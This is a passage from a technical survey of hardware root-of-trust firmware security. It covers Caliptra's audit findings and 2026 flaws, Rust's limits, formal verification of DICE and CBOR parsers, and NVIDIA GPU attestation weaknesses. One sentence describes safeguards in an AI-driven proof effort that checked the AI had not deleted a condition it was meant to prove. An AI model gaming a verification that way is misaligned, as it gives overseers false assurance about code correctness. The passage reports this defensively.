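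A programmer can avoid the panic by replacing the last line's range with `params.get_mut(2..2 + size)`. This returns either the requested bytes or nothing, and the program has to handle both cases before it can use the bytes. The function can then report a size error and continue with the next command, as some STMicroelectronics chips did in 2023. Panics are better suited to situations that no outside input should be able to cause.

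### The audit of Caliptra

*Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler et al., 2023) describes NCC Group's audit of Caliptra's Rust code before its first release. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on it and reported 26 findings: two high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational. The developers fixed 25 and accepted the risk of the remaining one.

Only one finding was a memory-corruption error in the firmware, and it closely resembles the TPM mistake. The ROM kept a log of measurements in an area of 1,024 bytes. In the auditors' example, each entry has 60 bytes:

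What the code checked: index × 60 ≤ 1,024

What it should have checked: (index + 1) × 60 ≤ 1,024

Entry 17 started at byte 1,020, so it passed the check, but it ended at byte 1,080 and overwrote 56 bytes of the next log. Rust did not stop this because the code built its slice from a raw address in an unsafe block. The auditors rated the risk low and did not determine what the overwrite could do. The repair removed this unsafe block and some others.

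Caliptra had hundreds of unsafe blocks, too many for the auditors to review them all, so they focused on those that outside input could reach. Most of the blocks they saw used fixed values such as register addresses, which an attacker cannot influence.

The two high-risk findings were logic errors. In one, the ROM checked in two steps whether another processor on the chip held a shared hash accelerator, and the accelerator's status could change between them. A malicious processor could exploit this to make the ROM verify genuine firmware but run something else. Rust's single-writer rule applies only within one program, so it did not cover the other processor. The developers moved firmware verification to a hash unit that only Caliptra can use.

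The other concerned the tree of keys that Caliptra derives for the rest of the chip. Adding a branch could change the keys in existing branches, so an attestation could contain a certificate for one key and a signature made with another.

Some smaller findings came from differences between the source code and the compiled program. The ROM's source code zeroed memory after use, but the compiler was free to remove this step because nothing read the memory afterwards. The source also seemed to repeat a check after a random delay to defend against voltage disturbances, but the compiled code fetched the values before the delay.

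### Caliptra's flaws in 2026

Caliptra's developers published at least five further flaws between June and August 2026, and none was an ordinary memory-safety error. The most relevant to attestation is in the ROM of versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), the ROM did not check the address from which it took a firmware update, so an attacker could change the firmware between verification and loading. Caliptra would still report the hash of the original firmware. The attacker must first control the firmware of the companion microcontroller, which runs code specific to each chip, and the flaw's severity score is 5.6 out of 10. Even so, this is the same kind of error as the high-risk race of 2023, because in both cases the ROM checks one thing and runs another.

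OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026) also involves unchecked addresses, in commands to the main firmware. The confirmed effect is denial of service, and anything worse depends on how the chip maker has connected Caliptra. Rust checks an index against the length of a slice, but it has no such limit for an address that firmware passes to other hardware on the chip.

Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026) describes a flaw found by NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research team. The main firmware tested a function's return value incorrectly, so an update to the companion controller could skip verification. Rust warns programmers when they ignore a returned error, but not when they test for the wrong one. Lutra Security lists versions 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 as fixed. The version range in OSV's entry of the same title (2026) gives 2.0.1 as the fixed version, but the entry's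 description lists 2.0.1 as affected. A vendor whose automated scan relies on that range could miss a vulnerable release.

The remaining two flaws concern cryptography and authorisation. OSV's *AES-256-GCM Authentication Tag Does Not Cover First Ciphertext Blocks* (2026) reports that, under certain conditions, the authentication tag on encrypted data did not cover the first part of the data, so someone could alter that part undetected. According to OSV's *Production Debug-Unlock Token Verification Missing Device Binding* (2026), a token for unlocking one chip's debugging port could work on another chip with the same unlock authority.

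### The same SPDM flaw in two languages

The SPDM mode-switch flaw, which Cremers and colleagues found in both the C and Rust implementations, is the clearest example of a problem Rust does not solve. Rust's checks did not help because the Responder made no invalid memory accesses.

A Rust programmer could have made the error impossible by giving each kind of handshake its own data type. A function that handles PSK_FINISH would then accept only a symmetric-key session, and the compiler would reject code that passed it a certificate session. But Rust does not require this, and a programmer who follows the standard's wording closely may not think of it.

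The flaws from earlier sections show how uneven the benefit would be:

| Flaw | Likely result in safe Rust |
|---|---|
| TPM length field, 2023 | Panic instead of memory corruption |
| Certificate overflow in AMD's firmware TPM | Panic |
| Use-after-free in AMD's SEV firmware | Compiler rejects the code |
| Intel AMT login check | Probably avoided, since comparing two slices also compares their lengths |
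| TPM slot reuse, 2026 | Depends on whether keys and hash calculations have separate types |
| TPM-FAIL timing leak | No change |
| AMD's EntrySign | No change |
| SPDM mode switch | No change |

### What still depends on C or closed code

The Rust SPDM code relies on outside cryptography libraries such as ring, which contains C and assembly code. The C version's head start also limits the use of the Rust version in products.

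Caliptra uses hardware for cryptography instead of a C library on the chip. Bryankel (2025), in *Caliptra 2.1*, counts 1,640,145 logic gates in the whole design, about 62% of them for cryptographic accelerators and for storing and moving keys. Rust does not protect against errors in those circuits. In the audited version, the project used the C library OpenSSL only in tests and in tools for building and signing firmware images. From version 2.0 on, the project also supplies a Rust reference ROM for the companion controller, along with the Tock kernel, a small operating system written in Rust.

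A TPM written in Rust may still depend on C code. Microsoft's OpenVMM is virtualization software written in Rust, but its virtual TPM calls the C reference implementation. Azure uses OpenHCL, which comes from the same codebase, so this arrangement is already in production. Rust cannot check memory accesses inside the C code, so each fix to the reference implementation still matters.

The server maker Oxide writes its root-of-trust firmware in Rust, but that could not prevent two flaws in the closed boot ROM of the NXP chip that runs the firmware. Oxide (2021) says it found the first, CVE-2021-31532, purely by chance. It believes that someone would have found the flaw much sooner if NXP had published the source code. In 2022 Oxide found the second, a buffer overflow in the ROM's code for reading firmware updates.

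NVIDIA began evaluating SPARK, a subset of the Ada language, in 2018 and has since used it for some of the security firmware in its chips. SPARK's tools can prove before a program runs that no array index will go out of range, so the finished program doesn't need a runtime bounds check or a panic when that check fails. NVIDIA applied SPARK to selected components, and the proofs do not cover C code that those components call.

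It is less clear how many chips with Caliptra are in use. Bryankel writes that Caliptra has been broadly adopted since version 1.0 but names no chip. Axiado says it has built Caliptra into its control chip and demonstrated it with AMD EPYC servers. This shows that the design works in silicon, but not that it is widely used.

### Do figures from phones apply?

The best-known measurements come from Google. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, after Google moved much of its new development to Rust and other memory-safe languages. The yearly number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall only because other flaws increased. Google left most of the old C and C++ code in place, and undiscovered errors in such code tend to become fewer as it ages.

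The direction of this result should carry over to firmware, but the size may not. Chromium's developers reported in 2020 that about 70% of their serious security flaws were memory errors, and that about half of those were use-after-free errors. Firmware often allocates little or no memory as it runs (libspdm's core never uses the heap), so it has fewer chances for use-after-free errors. It also needs more unsafe code than an ordinary application because it controls hardware directly.

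Kisliakov and colleagues judge from NCC Group's experience, not from a count, that memory errors are the main source of vulnerabilities in embedded systems. Caliptra, which is written in Rust, had one memory-corruption error among 26 audit findings and none among the five later flaws, which fits the expectation that memory-safe languages reduce such errors. There is no C version of Caliptra to compare it with, so nobody can calculate how many errors Rust prevented.

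### Size, certification and fixed ROM

Bounds checks and panic code take up space, which matters in a small ROM. Correct C code needs many of the same checks, so a memory-safe language adds only part of that space.

Certification can be a larger expense. A vendor that rewrites certified TPM firmware in Rust must certify it again, which is a reason to keep old C code that seems to work. Caliptra's adopters also have to pay for reviews. A manufacturer must complete a trademark audit before it can claim to use Caliptra, according to Keysight's *Caliptra™️Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*. Many combine this audit with a review under the Open Compute Project's SAFE programme. NCC Group, which carries out SAFE reviews, says they have no pass or fail result. A review shows only that somebody examined the firmware by a common method.

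In 2025, CHIPS Alliance described Caliptra as ready for FIPS 140-3, which does not mean it had been certified. In August 2026, CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced a talk by Samsung engineers about continuing work to meet FIPS requirements for Caliptra's storage-encryption feature.

Language choice matters most in mask ROM, where two of Caliptra's five flaws from 2026 occur. A flaw there that lets outside input trigger a panic would last as long as the chip, and an attacker who could supply that input at every start might keep the chip from booting.

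## What has been formally proved, and what do the proofs leave out?

Rust's bounds checks stop an out-of-bounds memory access while the program is running. With formal verification, programmers prove beforehand that no input can cause one. A proof can also cover problems Rust does not check for, such as a wrongly derived key or a timing leak, but only if someone first specifies exactly what the code should do.

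A proof about a protocol's design, such as the Tamarin proofs of SPDM, does not cover the code that implements it. *PA-Boot* (2022) likewise verifies the design of a boot protocol that detects when someone has replaced a processor in a multiprocessor machine. The proof has 306 lemmas and theorems in about 7,100 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The researchers also built a proof-of-concept implementation, but evaluated it by experiment rather than proof.

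### How programmers verify code

The TPM function CryptParameterDecryption, which could change two bytes beyond the end of a command, is a convenient example.

1. The programmer writes a specification. Here it could require the function to change only bytes inside the parameter area and to leave the correctly decrypted data there.
2. The programmer writes the function and annotates it with conditions, such as what a caller must guarantee and what must hold on each pass through a loop.
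3. A tool turns the code and annotations into logical formulas, and a program called a solver looks for values that break a condition. With the faulty length check, a claimed length of 100 in a 100-byte area is one such case, so the proof fails.
4. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the condition holds for every input. If it gets stuck, the programmer splits the proof into smaller lemmas.
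5. The tool removes the specifications and proofs and translates the rest into C or Rust. An ordinary compiler then turns that into firmware.

Much of the work on roots of trust uses F\*, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Low\* is a subset of F\* that a tool can translate into readable C. Code written in Pulse, a newer language inside F\*, can be translated into C or Rust. Pulse uses separation logic, which tracks which part of a program owns which memory, much as Rust's ownership rules do. Verus lets programmers add specifications and proofs directly to Rust code.

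### What a verified parser guarantees

EverParse is a library of verified components for building parsers. Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic*, extended it and used the result to build EverCBOR, a parser for CBOR. CBOR is a compact binary format for the kind of data that JSON holds as text, and some attestation protocols use it. In words, the theorem about EverCBOR's parser is:

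- It never reads or writes outside the memory it was given.
- It accepts an input exactly when the input begins with a valid encoding, as the formal specification defines it.
- Each value has only one valid encoding. If two inputs give the same value, their encodings are the same, byte for byte.

General CBOR allows more than one encoding of the same value. For example, the number 5 can appear as 05, 18 05 or 19 00 05. EverCBOR's parser accepts only the first, which is the form required by a stricter version called deterministic CBOR. The BERserk attack on RSA signatures exploited the same kind of flexibility in BER encoding.

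Ramananandro and colleagues used their tools to build software for COSE, a standard for signed CBOR messages. The software is strict enough to reject some messages that the standard allows, because their senders did not use the deterministic encoding.

EverCBOR has about 6,000 lines of specification and 26,000 lines of implementation and proof, which take ten minutes to check on 24 processor cores. The generated C code was faster than the unverified libraries QCBOR and TinyCBOR at a set of lookups in a large table (138 microseconds, compared with 282 and 306), but slower at parsing large nested arrays (4.9 seconds, compared with less than 3 for each of the others). The difference would hardly matter for attestation, because parsing a signed message took 2.4 microseconds and checking its signature took at least 57.

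Microsoft already uses verified parsers in its operating system and cloud infrastructure, mostly for simpler network formats.

### DICE\* through one boot

Tao, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *DICE*, verified code for the start of a DICE boot, where a bug is hardest to repair. The verified code includes the DICE engine, which runs first and is usually in ROM, and the next firmware layer, L0. L0 derives a long-term device key from the secret the engine passes to it. It derives a second key, the alias key, from that secret and the measurement of the following layer, L1. L0 then signs a certificate for the alias key.

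| Step | What the proofs cover | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Engine checks L0's signature | The signature algorithm, through a verified library | That the engine performs the check, which is not in its main theorem |
| Engine derives L0's secret | The result matches the specification | The function that fetches the chip's secret |
| Engine cuts off access to the chip's secret | The engine calls the function that does this | That the function works on the actual chip |
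| Engine erases its working memory | The engine erases it only after cutting off access | The function that does the erasing |
| L0 derives its keys | Both key pairs match the specification | The measurement of L1, which L0 receives as an input |
| L0 issues the certificate | Every byte matches the specification | The manufacturer's certificate for the device key |

Tao and colleagues proved that two different measurements cannot produce the same certificate bytes, because each encoding stands for exactly one value. Otherwise, an attacker might load malicious firmware and still get a certificate that matched the genuine version's.

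The proofs also rule out timing leaks like the one in TPM-FAIL, at least in the source code. Secret bytes have their own data type, and the tool rejects any code that branches on them or uses them to choose a memory address. Intel's TPM apparently skipped leading zeros in a secret number, and code that did so would not pass this check.

But the table's right-hand column includes important steps. If other code passed L0 the wrong measurement, L0 would issue a valid certificate for firmware the device was not running. The step that cuts off access to the chip's secret is also weaker in practice than in the theorem. On the STM32 microcontroller that Tao and colleagues used, the function for this step is empty because the chip has no separate command for it. Instead, the bootloader has to hide the secret by leaving the processor's secure mode, and nobody had verified the bootloader.

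The verified engine is 205 lines of C, while the unverified bootloader and chip-specific functions total 853. Tao and colleagues separated the two so that a manufacturer could reuse the verified part and audit only the rest.

The verified version ran its two layers in 897 milliseconds, compared with 1,099 for a hand-written version, and was 4 KB smaller. These results show that verified code can be fast and small enough for a microcontroller. The two versions used different signature algorithms, so the comparison doesn't show that verification made the code faster.

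### Other verified components

DICE\* gets its cryptography from HACL\*, a library written in Low\*. Each algorithm in HACL\* has a short mathematical specification, and the proof shows that the optimised code always gives the same result as the specification. The specification is not proved correct, so the developers run it on standard test cases. EverCrypt extends this approach by combining verified C with verified assembly code. Firefox and the Linux kernel both contain code from EverCrypt, so verified cryptography has the clearest record of use in products in this field.

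Verified certificate parsers are further from use in firmware. According to Ramananandro and colleagues, ASN1\* proves that DER gives each value a single encoding, but it produces OCaml code. ARMOR, which checks whole X.509 certificate chains, produces Haskell. Both languages normally need a runtime system to manage memory, which suits a verifier on a server better than boot firmware. Vest, a parser generator for Verus, produces Rust but does not support formats that can nest to any depth. *VUPER* (2026) verifies a parser for UPER, a different ASN.1 encoding, so the parser would not read a DER certificate.

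The DICE Protection Environment (DPE) extends DICE to machines whose chips each have their own boot sequence. A DPE server keeps the derived secrets and gives its clients only public information, such as certificates. A verified version written in Pulse has about 3,000 lines and translates to 1,955 lines of Rust. Its proofs show that each session goes through the boot steps in the right order and that simultaneous sessions do not interfere with each other. A similar proof for an SPDM Responder could have exposed the mode-switch flaw, but it would have required a state machine, which SPDM 1.2 lacked.

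VRASED, described in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018), also proves part of the hardware. It runs on the MSP430, a very small microcontroller. When a verifier sends a challenge, code in ROM computes:

report = HMAC(KDF(device key, challenge), memory contents)

The chip reads its memory when the request arrives, so the measurement is more current than one taken at boot. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) explains how the proofs fit together. The HMAC code comes from HACL\*, and a hardware module monitors seven of the processor's signals for violations of the rules that protect the key. The researchers proved the software and hardware properties separately, then proved that together they make the report unforgeable and keep the key secret. The approach depends on a simple processor, and moving it to another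 chip requires engineers to describe that chip's behaviour and adapt the proofs.

Large companies have also applied lighter methods to existing code. Tao and colleagues cite work that proved memory safety for the boot code in Amazon's data centres, but not that the code behaves correctly. *Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes checking firmware for Arm's confidential-computing system with a tool that searches a program's possible executions for violations. Others had already verified parts of this firmware, but Wu and colleagues warn that a single tool can miss bugs. Their tool found cases where the specification failed.

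### When the specification is wrong or too narrow

A proof shows only that the code matches the specification. The DICE\* specification hashes the chip's secret before using it as an HMAC key, but the equation in the DICE\* paper uses the secret directly. The difference seems harmless, but someone who implemented the equation would get different keys from the same chip. The proof doesn't establish which version the designers intended.

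Writing a specification can also reveal errors in a standard. The COSE standard comes with a non-binding, machine-readable summary of its message formats. When Ramananandro and colleagues formalised this summary, they found two places where it disagreed with the binding text. For example, it allowed two header fields to appear together, which the text forbids. A parser could have been proved correct against the uncorrected summary and still accepted forbidden messages.

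A specification can be correct but cover too little. *Pre-QED* (2026) gives the example of a small library that reads data from a buffer piece by piece. The library limits each read as follows:

Limit in the code: buffer size

Correct limit: buffer size − current position

An automated tool correctly proved that the library's fuzzing harness could not crash on any input up to 64 MB, but the library's bounds check still had a bug. It did not subtract the current position from the buffer size, an omission much like the one in the TPM code. With a 100-byte buffer, a first read of 64 bytes is safe, but a second 64-byte read starts at byte 64 and runs 28 bytes past the end. The proof did not cover the bug because the harness made only one read, so the position was always zero. A fuzzer using that harness would miss the bug for the same reason.

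### The dispute over libcrux

libcrux is a cryptographic library written in Rust. It includes verified implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum algorithms that SPDM 1.4 supports. Verification has found real flaws in this area. Bhargavan, in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, says that work on the library's proofs exposed KyberSlash, a timing leak in widely copied code for the algorithm behind ML-KEM. The leaking code divided secret numbers, and the time this took depended on their values.

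*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in code without proofs. One of the nine was a byte-order error that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another could make a program reuse a nonce, a value that must be different for each encrypted message.

The other four errors were in the specifications and proofs. They included a wrong constant for ML-KEM and a wrong definition of multiplication for ML-DSA. The ML-DSA error undermined the proofs for a fast version of the code that uses special processor instructions, because those proofs relied on that definition.

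In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (February 2026), Bhargavan replied that the library's developers always explain to users what they have verified, and said they were revising their documentation to make it clearer. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) quotes Bhargavan as saying in the same reply that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, and the paper is a preprint. Both sides have an interest in the outcome.

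The four errors don't necessarily contradict the developers' statement. They are in specifications and proofs, which don't run on a device, so the program may still be correct. But users can no longer rely on the affected proofs to show that the program is correct. The other nine flaws are a more ordinary problem. A product runs the whole library, and its users may not know which parts have proofs.

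### Compilers, hardware and physical attacks

The proofs about DICE\* apply to the generated C code. A normal compiler such as gcc could introduce an error or add secret-dependent branches to code that had none. The verified compiler CompCert preserves both the program's meaning and its protection against timing leaks, but a manufacturer would have to use it.

Some tools work in the other direction and translate existing Rust code into F\* for the proof. Engineers can keep writing ordinary Rust, but the proof is about the translation. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) examined one such tool, hax, which transforms the code in 35 phases. He found places where the F\* version behaves differently from the original in ways that matter for security.

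Physical attacks are mostly outside the proofs. Tao and colleagues exclude fault injection, the technique that *faulTPM* used against AMD's Secure Processor. A proof holds only if the processor executes each instruction correctly, which a voltage disturbance can prevent. Attacks on speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether it needs them, are also excluded. Large data-centre processors speculate, unlike many small microcontrollers.

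The type of F\* theorem that DICE\* uses guarantees that any result a function returns is correct, but it doesn't rule out the function running forever, even on working hardware.

### Cost and size

The SPDM protocol proofs took three researchers three to four months, or at most about twelve person-months. For code, line counts give a rough idea of the work. DICE\* has 24,774 lines of F\*, which produce 5,256 lines of C, a ratio of nearly five to one, excluding HACL\* and the parser library, which the researchers could reuse. At the same ratio, a firmware project of 100,000 lines would need more than 470,000 lines of F\*.

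The main argument that proof is feasible for a root of trust is that its code is small. This is also the code that most needs to be correct. Errors are expensive to repair even outside the ROM, because updating L0 changes the device's identity, so the manufacturer's certificate no longer matches. Tao and colleagues point out that replacing certificates in the field may mean recalling devices.

Designers can also reduce how much they need to prove. About two-thirds of the F\* code for L0 deals with certificates and their encoding. Caliptra's fixed-length certificate templates should leave much less to verify.

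Formal proofs of thoroughly tested code may provide assurance rather than uncover new bugs. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that its proofs had found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, though they revealed missing and incorrect safety notes. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), however, describes an error that proof work exposed in a Rust version of a hash function used by ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The error could produce several wrong bytes when a program asked for output in stages. The library's developers found the same error independently by comparing implementations.

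AI may make verification considerably cheaper. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports a full verification in Verus that took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in API charges, without changing the library's executable code. The system had safeguards against cheating, such as checking that the AI had not deleted a condition it was supposed to prove. The figure excludes some human work, because the AI started with a description of what each public function should do and a library of facts it could assume. The verification covered only the portable version, not the faster versions for particular processors.

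Keeping the proofs valid takes continuing work as the firmware changes. A computer can recheck all the DICE\* proofs in about 12 minutes, so a vendor could do this after every change. But if a change breaks a proof, someone who understands both the firmware and the proof has to repair it. If an engineer edits the generated C directly to fix an urgent problem, the proof no longer applies to the code in the product. In 2024 slides on DICE, Mihalcea asked whether current tools could produce verified code that is also readable and maintainable enough for use in the field.

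## What is known about flaws in AI accelerators' own security firmware?

NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code for the security firmware in its AI chips, so nobody outside the company can verify it as Tao and colleagues verified DICE\*. Even so, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs are the best-documented case among AI accelerators, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. They were also the only accelerators with large-scale confidential computing in September 2025, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

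Confidential computing on a GPU extends to the GPU the protection that AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX gives a virtual machine. The customer's data and model are encrypted on the way from the protected virtual machine to the GPU, so the cloud provider cannot read them. As with SEV, the customer asks for an attestation before sending anything.

### The root of trust in an NVIDIA H100

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how this works on the H100, from the generation NVIDIA calls Hopper. The researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, combined NVIDIA's patents and talks with recordings of the traffic between its driver and the GPU. They describe three small security processors on the chip:

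- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware for the next processor.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and acts as an SPDM Responder.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) holds the GPU's identity key and probably produces the attestation reports.

Start-up and attestation then go roughly as follows.

1. The FSP's boot ROM checks the signature on the FSP's firmware. Some boards have a separate Microchip controller that checks it too.
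2. NVIDIA's driver, running in the customer's virtual machine, hands over the GSP's firmware in two parts. The FSP checks NVIDIA's signature on the first part, which then checks the second.
3. During start-up the driver, as SPDM Requester, sets up a session with the GSP. Both sides derive 44 keys from the session's shared secret, each for a different kind of traffic.
4. The GPU combines a secret in its fuses with the firmware measurements to derive an attestation key, much as in DICE. The identity key signs a certificate for it.
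5. A verifier program in the virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
6. The verifier fetches the signed report, which has 64 measurement records, and compares them with reference values in files that NVIDIA has signed. If they match, the user can put the GPU into service.

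It is still unclear which processor handles attestation in NVIDIA's accelerators. In a 2023 talk, NVIDIA said it was the FSP, while its patents describe SEC2 doing it. Gu and colleagues think which one it is makes no difference to security because the customer has to trust both. But it would matter to anyone judging how serious a newly published SEC2 flaw was.

### Weaknesses around the H100's firmware

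Gu and colleagues could not observe the security processors running, so they tested what a malicious host could see and change from outside. The host can normally reach the GPU's control registers through a 16 MB window of memory addresses, and the researchers read all 4.2 million positions in it. With confidential computing on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what each register does, so outsiders can't tell whether any of these is dangerous.

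They also traced six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, and reported several weaknesses to NVIDIA:

- The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GSP but leaves the queue's bookkeeping in plain text, in memory that the host can change. A malicious host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands.
- When the GPU erases a customer's data from its memory, the signal that the job is finished has no protection, so the host could tamper with it.
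- Large memory transfers through the GSP take measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size.

None of these flaws would let an attacker forge an attestation report. They came mostly from adding encryption to older software that had trusted the host. The researchers could not reach a conclusion about CUDA, the NVIDIA software that AI programs use to run calculations on the GPU, because the relevant parts are closed source.

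### Flaws in NVIDIA's bulletins

Few flaws in the firmware itself are public, and most of those are described in only a sentence or two. They affect HGX boards, which carry the GPUs in data-centre servers, and the DGX Spark, a desktop computer for AI work.

| Component | Kind of error | Stated effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper HGX management controller (CVE-2024-0114) | Administrator of another controller gains full access | Code execution, data tampering, disclosure | Firmware 1.6.0 |
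| Hopper GPU start-up firmware (CVE-2024-0141) | Tenant can write to an unsupported register | Denial of service | Firmware 1.6.0 |
| Hopper GPU start-up firmware (CVE-2025-23301) | Configuration permits unsafe debug access | Denial of service | Firmware after 1.7.1 |
| Hopper NVSwitch, which connects GPUs (CVE-2025-23302) | Configuration permits unsafe debug access | Denial of service | Later firmware |
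| B300 microcontroller (CVE-2025-33242) | Attacker can change unsupported registers | Denial of service, data tampering | March 2026 update |
| DGX Spark firmware (14 flaws, 2025) | Memory errors, resource reuse, wrong control flow | Up to code execution | Release OTA0 |
| DGX Spark system firmware (CVE-2026-47626) | Out-of-bounds write | Up to code execution | Version 1.110.13 |
| DGX Spark firmware (CVE-2026-24225) | Out-of-bounds read | Disclosure | Version 1.110.13 |

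The most serious HGX flaw was in the board's management controller. NVD's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail* explains that someone with administrator access to the server's management controller could also gain administrator access to the HGX controller. The UAE Cyber Security Council rates its severity 8.1. Vulners' *PT-2025-38286* describes what looks like the same weakness in the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems.

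This controller does not sign the GPU's attestation reports. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model that already includes an attacker who may control the server's management controller and try to install altered GPU firmware. The GPU's signature checks are supposed to block such firmware, so an attacker would need a further flaw to defeat attestation.

The flaw in the GPU's start-up firmware could let a tenant, meaning a customer with access to the GPU, put it into a bad state (GCVE, 2025). This breaks no guarantee about secrecy, and confidential computing doesn't promise availability, but one customer could disrupt a machine that the next one needs.

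The two debug flaws are harder to judge. Debug access lets an engineer inspect the inside of a chip, and GCVE files the NVSwitch flaw under a category for internal assets that such access exposes. Yet GCVE's record and CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025), which covers the GPU flaw, mention only denial of service as an effect. NVIDIA may have established that the flaws exposed nothing secret, but the public text gives no reasons, so a customer can't check.

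The B300 entry is equally brief. Vulners' *CVE-2025-33242* attributes the flaw to the CX8 microcontroller (MCU), and AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Megatron LM) Products March 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) dates the fix to 24 March.

The DGX Spark's record looks more like those of Intel and AMD. Several of its 14 flaws from November 2025 were in firmware called SROOT, and BeyondMachines lists null-pointer errors and cases where an attacker could make the firmware reuse a resource. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) rated one of the 14 critical. An out-of-bounds write followed in August 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) scores it at 8.2, and exploiting it requires privileged access. The Spark has a different chip from the data-centre GPUs, and nothing public shows how much firmware they share.

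In its list of acknowledgements, NVIDIA credits its own Offensive Security Research team with finding all 14 of the 2025 flaws and Alex Matrosov with finding the two from 2026. It names nobody for the five HGX flaws in the table, which suggests that NVIDIA found them itself or that the finders wanted no credit.

### Borrowed GPU reports

A more direct attack on GPU attestation does not require a flaw in the GPU's firmware. *TEE.fail* describes how an attacker with physical access can place a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory and record the traffic. On Intel machines, the researchers obtained the key that signs the processor's attestations. An attacker with this key can run a customer's virtual machine without protection and still send a valid report that the machine is protected.

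The GPU should then be a second obstacle, but its attestation report does not identify the virtual machine that uses it. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that the attacker can therefore "borrow" a report from a genuine GPU elsewhere. A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can forward it to that GPU, which signs a fresh report. SecurityWeek notes that the attack works against the newest Intel and AMD protections, and that both companies responded with advisories.

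The remedy is to bind the reports together. Intel, which runs its own verification service for NVIDIA GPUs, calls GPU-only attestation incomplete. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), still a draft, proposes a format for results in which the processor, virtual machine and GPUs are cryptographically bound to each other, for use in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A 2026 talk by NVIDIA's Rob Nertney, announced by the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), lists such binding among the industry's unsolved problems. Binding would stop a borrowed report as long as the processor's key was safe, but an attacker who had stolen that key could probably sign a false binding.

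Large AI jobs use many GPUs at once, which creates another gap in attestation. On the B300, the provider's software divides a shared network of GPUs among customers. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a customer can verify each GPU's mode and readiness but cannot yet get attested evidence of that software, its configuration or the routes it has set up.

Attestation can also fail for a genuine GPU. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by burning fuses that permanently turn off a faulty memory channel. This changes the GPU's measurements, so a repaired GPU fails attestation with certain driver versions. NVIDIA rightly says this is not a vulnerability, but operators who get used to false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

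### AMD, Google and Caliptra

No comparable public study seems to exist of the security processors in AMD's or Google's AI accelerators. Both companies founded Caliptra with Microsoft and NVIDIA in 2022, and Microsoft said in its announcement that the intended chips included GPUs and other accelerators.

No public evidence confirms that any AI accelerator now on sale uses Caliptra as its root of trust, and it is hard to tell which companies have moved beyond planning to use it. CHIPS Alliance calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server products, meaning that the companies have promised to build it into a coming generation. The statement names no finished chip, and "server products" need not include AMD's accelerators. According to CHIPS Alliance, engineers from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA are due to speak about Caliptra and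 related projects at an October 2026 conference, which shows that work is continuing but not which products contain Caliptra.

### Open code, closed code and outside reviews

NVIDIA has published the source code of its Linux kernel driver and of nvTrust, its attestation software. nvTrust includes a Python development kit and a program that checks a GPU's report locally. Anyone can read the code that compares the measurements, but even the local check relies on NVIDIA's servers for reference values and revocation status.

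Confident Security has written an alternative in Go, called go-nvtrust. The company's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust* explains that the program collects evidence from GPUs and NVSwitches and sends it to NVIDIA's own service for the verdict. Customers who use it therefore still rely on NVIDIA to evaluate the evidence.

No flaw in nvTrust or these verifiers appears to have been publicly disclosed. Python code is more likely to have dangerous logic errors than memory corruption.

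The GPU's firmware is closed. The GSP's two firmware files come with the driver, so anyone can get a copy, but the FSP's boot ROM is inside the chip. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's public documents mostly show the three security processors as boxes in diagrams.

Vendors can let an outside firm review closed firmware without publishing its code. The Open Compute Project announced SAFE, a programme for such reviews, in 2023. One aim, according to the project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*, is to overcome vendors' reluctance to share source code with independent testers. The first reviewers were Atredis Partners, IOActive and NCC Group, and the project named AMD, SK Hynix and Intel as the first participating vendors.

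A review begins with a threat model. The vendor and reviewer can include physical attacks in the scope. In that case, IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) recommends also examining the chip's hardware design. The vendor receives a confidential full report, and the public can see only a short signed one.

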